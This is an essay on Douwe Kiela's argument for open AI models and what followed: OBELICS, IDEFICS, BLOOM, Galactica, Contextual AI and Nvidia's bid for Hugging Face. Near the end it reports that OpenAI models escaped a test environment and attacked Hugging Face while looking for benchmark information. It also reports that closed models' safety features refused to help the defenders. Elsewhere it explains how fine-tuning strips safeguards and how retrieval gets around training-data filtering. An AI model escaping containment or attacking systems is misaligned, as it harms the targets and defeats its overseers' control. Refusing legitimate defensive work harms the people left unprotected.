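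The team started with 41.2 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing duplicates, poor text and pages in other languages left 1.1 billion. They then removed menus, advertisements and logos, followed by low-quality or pornographic text and images. They checked 250 of the finished documents by hand and found that in 90% of them, all the images clearly related to the text.

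They also tested whether whole pages were better training material than captioned images. A model trained on the pages reached the same performance with about a tenth as many images. It did better on average, especially at answering questions about pictures, though captioned images had a slight advantage for tasks such as writing captions. This gain in data efficiency came from giving the model more text around each image. It differs somewhat from the gain Kiela had talked about, because the experiment did not test whether images help a model learn language.

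To address the copyright problem, the team included the web addresses of the images in the dataset instead of the images themselves, leaving users to download them, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OBELICS*. The team also removed images whose creators had opted out of AI training. It mistakenly left in whole pages that had opted out, about 4% of the total, and later offered a corrected version.

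Sharing addresses makes the dataset less reproducible than Kiela had wanted, because images disappear from the web. The team itself could download only 55% of the images it had links to. Two people who download OBELICS a few years apart won't get exactly the same data.

OBELICS was the main training material for IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model that takes in text and images and produces text. Hugging Face released IDEFICS in August 2023, according to the podcast Latent Space. The model reproduced Flamingo, which DeepMind had described but not released. The team trained new layers to connect an existing image encoder to Meta's language model LLaMA.

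That design owes little to FLAVA, which fills in gaps rather than writing answers. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* describes the whole field as moving from models like FLAVA towards ones that generate text. FLAVA's data did carry over. According to the model card for Hugging Face's IDEFICS, FLAVA's public image-text pairs supplied almost 3% of the training text. Researchers still use FLAVA occasionally. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) included it as the only model in the study that does not generate text one piece at a time.

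Kiela had a modest part in both OBELICS and IDEFICS. He is tenth of the 12 OBELICS authors and one of four "senior contributors", but not one of the six equal leads. The IDEFICS model card lists him among the many people who supported the core team. Singh, FLAVA's first author, was in the core team and was an OBELICS lead, so he is the clearest link between the Facebook work and the finished model. Kiela probably helped shape the project in 2022, but the author lists don't show how much.

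With 32 worked examples in its prompt, IDEFICS matched or beat Flamingo on four of eight tasks. One of the four was captioning images from COCO, which was also in IDEFICS's training data, so that comparison isn't quite fair. On Hateful Memes, a test whose development Kiela had led at Facebook, IDEFICS scored 52.5 and Flamingo scored 70.0, while guessing would score 50. IDEFICS's group score on Winoground was 8.0, lower than FLAVA's.

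The model card also shows how hard it was to live up to the charter. The group had wanted to prevent careless medical use, but when someone showed IDEFICS an X-ray and asked about medical problems, it diagnosed a collapsed lung. Anyone who downloaded the model could use it this way, though Hugging Face strongly discouraged this use.

IDEFICS was an open model with public training data and code, but LLaMA's licence limited it to non-commercial research. Hugging Face's *Introducing Idefics2* (2024) announced a successor a tenth the size, which was better at reading text in images and had a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use.

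## Kiela's case for open models, and what followed

Kiela made his fullest case for openness in the interview that Unusual Ventures published on 7 February 2023. He had left Hugging Face by then, but in the interview he speaks as an employee and says Meta's language model Galactica had come out the day before. Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022, so he was speaking on 16 November, two weeks before ChatGPT's release.

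### The argument

Kiela ran several claims together, and some of them hold up much better than others.

Kiela's most modest argument is that science goes better when researchers share their results and their failures. He discussed this in the Stanford interview, although Potts stated most of the argument. Potts thought that a lab releasing a model should also release the training data, so that experts could look for problems directly instead of guessing from the model's output. He thought they were bound to find something harmful, and he wanted the field to treat such discoveries as normal, not as a reason to keep models private. Kiela replied, "Exactly." He also liked the idea of an independent ethics review board for the whole field, so he didn't think publishing everything would be enough.

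Kiela also told Unusual Ventures that it was "very unhealthy" for a model like GPT-3 to be "essentially just controlled by a bunch of Silicon Valley tech bros". He called this "almost a moral, philosophical argument", and it would apply even if the owners behaved well.

Downloadable weights take some power away from a model's owner, who can no longer cut people off, raise the price or change the model they use. But they don't give the public any say in what the owner builds next. Kiela expected the largest models to keep coming from companies like Google and OpenAI. He was "very bullish on OpenAI" because it could see how people wanted to use language models and train on that data. A company can keep both advantages even if it publishes its weights.

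He also argued that outsiders can examine an open model. With BLOOM, they could look at the training data and try to work out why the model had written something. He expected this to matter more as people asked AI systems to justify their answers.

Last, Kiela questioned the motives of companies that sold access to their models through an API. The companies said this let them stop people from using a model for misinformation and other abuse. Kiela thought this "a very convenient argument" for anyone wanting to make money from the technology. He accepted that some people might believe it, but suspected that some of those at the top were endorsing it "almost cynically".

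OpenAI had given him some grounds for suspicion. When it launched its API in June 2020, it listed three reasons for not releasing the models themselves, and the first was that selling access would pay for its research. The others were that large models are hard for most people to run, and that an API makes it easier to respond to misuse.

But OpenAI's commercial interest in closed models does not make its case for them wrong. Hugging Face had an interest too, since the Hub depends on open models. Kiela said in the same interview that the company was trying to grow its community as large as possible and was not yet focused on making money. Dismissing OpenAI's case because of a commercial motive would also mean dismissing Hugging Face's case for open models.

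### How open BLOOM was

BLOOM, Kiela's favourite example, is the best test of these claims. He said "we" had developed it, though BigScience was under way before he joined Hugging Face. The model has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. BigScience trained it on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia chips in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth roughly €3 million.

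A large group outside the richest companies could build a model on this scale, but only because a government lent it the machine. Anyone could download BLOOM, but running it was also hard. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 352 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer could hold in memory, so most people who wanted to use the model still needed somebody else's servers.

The list of languages makes the model seem slightly more multilingual than it is. About 30% of the training text was English, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, made up less than a millionth.

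Kiela's statement that people could look at the training data was partly right. The full collection, ROOTS, is 1.6 terabytes. BigScience documented its sources and opened parts of it to people who accepted an ethical charter, but the separate sources kept their own licences, and nobody could just download the whole collection. In early 2023 Aleksandra Piktus and colleagues published a search engine for all of ROOTS. It returns short excerpts, so users can check whether a sentence was in the training data. They can't tell from this whether the sentence caused a particular answer, because a model draws on many texts at once.

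He went too far in saying that no other model offered this. The research group EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and people could download all of its training data, the Pile. BLOOM was nearly nine times as large, and Kiela may have meant only models of that size.

BigScience released BLOOM under a "responsible AI licence", which lets people use and modify the model but prohibits a list of uses, such as interpreting medical results or publishing its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the restrictions too. BLOOM is therefore not open source by the usual definition, which rules out limits on what people use a program for. Kiela called these licences "really great for responsible usage of AI", so his case for open models allowed for conditions on their use. The conditions are only legal ones, though, and somebody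 has to notice a violation before anyone can enforce them.

#### Was it as good as GPT-3?

Kiela told Unusual Ventures that BLOOM and Meta's OPT were perhaps not as good as GPT-3 but were "probably quite close to the original GPT-3". The best check is HELM, a large comparison of language models that Stanford researchers published the same week. In their paper on BLOOM, the BigScience researchers used HELM's results on English tasks to judge their model roughly as accurate as the first version of GPT-3. OPT did somewhat better than BLOOM.

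That supports Kiela, and the test was hard for BLOOM, which was trained mostly on languages other than English. But his qualification matters, because the open models had caught up with the 2020 version of GPT-3, which customers had little reason to use by November 2022. OpenAI was by then selling later versions, trained further with human feedback, that scored well ahead of BLOOM on HELM. Kiela attributed the gap to "a ton of product work" and to the data OpenAI collected from its users.

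### Galactica and the case for keeping control

Kiela called Galactica "just insanely good." Meta's researchers had trained the model on scientific papers, textbooks and other reference material. Kiela noted that it beat BLOOM and OPT on BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks. Those scores came from the developers' own paper, released the day before, and he had spent much of the year warning people not to rely on such scores.

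Meta closed Galactica's public demo on 17 November, the day after he spoke. Users had quickly found that the model made things up in the confident style of a scientific article. According to MIT Technology Review, it invented papers, sometimes attributing them to real authors, and wrote an encyclopaedia entry on the history of bears in space.

Both sides of the debate can cite this episode as evidence. Thousands of strangers found in two days what the benchmark scores had not shown, and Kiela and Potts had said that this was the purpose of openness. But Meta could end the demo only because it ran on Meta's servers. The weights stayed available to researchers, and Meta could not withdraw the copies that people had already made.

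OpenAI had raised this problem in 2020, writing that with an open-source model, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". This claim is about how downloads work, so its truth doesn't depend on OpenAI's income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, accepts that open-weight models bring large benefits, especially to researchers and countries with less money. But it warns that developers cannot recall them, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace when it happens on private machines.

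People usually remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more, on examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse. The extra training only changes whether the model gives out knowledge it already has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start by filtering text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no visible loss of other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool, so retrieval, Kiela's speciality, is a way around this defence.

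Before OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers deliberately trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see how bad the worst case would be. Eric Wallace, who had led the 20-round experiment with Kiela, also led this study. The altered model remained weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. So OpenAI did not treat its safety argument as a permanent excuse for withholding all weights, although it kept its strongest models closed. The result applies only to the model tested. A more capable one could fail the same test, so its developer would need to test it before releasing it.

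#### Between open and closed

Developers have more than two choices. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director and formerly of OpenAI, described six:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
- Gradual release: the developer gives access in stages and watches what happens.
- Hosted access: people use the model on the developer's website, like the Galactica demo.
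- API access: programmers can build on the model but can't download it, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable: people get the weights but not everything behind them, as with OPT.
- Fully open: people get the weights, data and code. Solaiman put BLOOM here.

Each step down the list lets outsiders study more and leaves the owner with less control. Solaiman did not recommend one level for every model, and thought developers needed safeguards at all of them. This approach is more useful than Kiela's version of the dispute because it lets a developer open a small model completely and release a riskier one in stages. Some arguments for outside scrutiny can also be satisfied without publishing weights. A developer could give only independent auditors full access, though the public would then have to trust the developer's choice of auditors.

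At least one later event has confirmed Kiela's worry about depending on a few owners. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). The models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information about the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Hugging Face's staff asked leading American closed models for help responding, but those models' safety features blocked the requests. The staff contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves.

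Keeping the attacking models' weights private had not prevented the attack, and the defenders needed a model whose owner could not refuse them. But a model that will help a defender analyze an attack may well help an attacker plan one. The incident is good evidence that people need some capable models outside the control of a few companies, but much weaker evidence that developers should release every model.

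### Contextual AI

Kiela doesn't seem to have said publicly why he left Hugging Face at the end of 2022, but he did explain why he and Amanpreet Singh, FLAVA's first author, founded Contextual AI. VentureBeat reported in June 2023 that the company had 12 people and $20 million from investors. It planned to sell language models to businesses, and the founders listed the problems they wanted to solve: privacy, hallucinations, out-of-date knowledge, cost and delay, regulatory compliance, and the difficulty of adapting a model to one company's needs.

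They saw no point in paying for a model that knew Shakespeare and quantum physics if all it had to do was solve a company's problem. Kiela had made a similar point to startup founders the previous November, when he said the real money would be in products for particular industries.

The founders also repeated his argument about power. They wrote that it was "very dangerous" to leave language models "only in the hands of a few incumbent big tech corporations". They promised to use open-source software as much as they could and to give something back.

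Contextual AI did publish the code for several research projects, including HALOs, a library for training models on human feedback, and GritLM, which handles both retrieval and writing. Its page on the Hub lists 81 models. Contextual AI's *Our Research* also includes OLMoE, a small language model from September 2024 that the company developed with the Allen Institute for AI. Its makers released the weights, training data and code, so it was more open than BLOOM.

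Contextual AI did not open its main product as it had opened OLMoE. Kiela's *Announcing the General Availability of the Contextual AI Platform* presented a commercial service for building AI agents that search a company's documents and reason about what they find. The platform did benefit from Meta's openness, since Google Cloud's *Contextual AI* says the company built it by fine-tuning Meta's downloadable Llama models, something a startup could hardly have done with GPT-3.

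The company's rerankers fall between open and closed. A reranker re-sorts the passages a search has found so that the most useful come first. Contextual AI at first offered one within its agents and through an API. For version 2, it released the weights in three sizes, along with three datasets for repeating its tests. But the licence on the largest model allows only non-commercial use (Halal and Agrawal, 2025, *Contextual AI Reranker v2 6B*). Researchers can study the model, but a business that wants to build on it needs another arrangement, such as paying for the API.

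Kiela was now selling access to a model. This was consistent with his earlier criticism, which was of companies that presented a commercial choice as a safety measure. Contextual AI seems to have kept its product private because it wanted customers to pay.

### Google DeepMind

In May 2026 Kiela went to Google, one of the incumbents. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind would hire him and more than 20 Contextual AI researchers and license the company's technology for roughly $100 million. Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) put the payment at $80 million to $90 million. Both relied on unnamed sources, and Google declined to comment to Reuters. Contextual AI continued under an interim chief executive.

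The deal moved people and technology from a small company to a very large one, the sort of concentration the founders had warned about. It is weak evidence of what Kiela now believes, because people change jobs for many reasons and DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models, though it keeps its main Gemini models closed. His clearest later statements on openness are the launch pledge and an April interview with The Stanford Daily, both from 2023. In the interview, he stressed the importance of open academic research on language models. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn or repeated these statements since joining DeepMind.

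### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

Hugging Face has also agreed to sell itself to the chipmaker Nvidia, a much larger company. News of the deal broke in late August 2026, and the two companies signed it on 2 September. Nvidia announced it the next day and gave the price as $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of that would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay.

Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that regulators still had to clear the purchase. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

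Nvidia has promised that the Hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, and it has good reason to want many open models, since people who run their own models need chips. By Kiela's standard, Nvidia's argument for openness is very convenient, but like OpenAI's argument for APIs, it could still be true.

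The promise leaves room for subtler pressure. Fortune (2026) described an industry debate over whether developers will design models for Nvidia's chips first if that becomes the easiest way to launch them on the Hub, which could happen without Nvidia forbidding anything. The promise also depends on who is in charge. When Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent defender of open models, left his post on 12 November, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue publicly restated his commitment to open source (Le Monde Informatique, *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later.

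Kiela wanted to keep a few companies from controlling AI, but he also hoped that Hugging Face would become "a central hub in this whole development". It has become one, and the Hub now has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Whoever owns it can therefore decide what to host, what to promote and which hardware to support best.

People who have downloaded BLOOM can keep running it whatever happens to Hugging Face, and its licence lets them share it from another site. They could not do that with a model behind an API, so this part of Kiela's argument still holds if Hugging Face changes owner. Moving the Hub's users would be much harder than moving the weights, because each user is there partly for the others.
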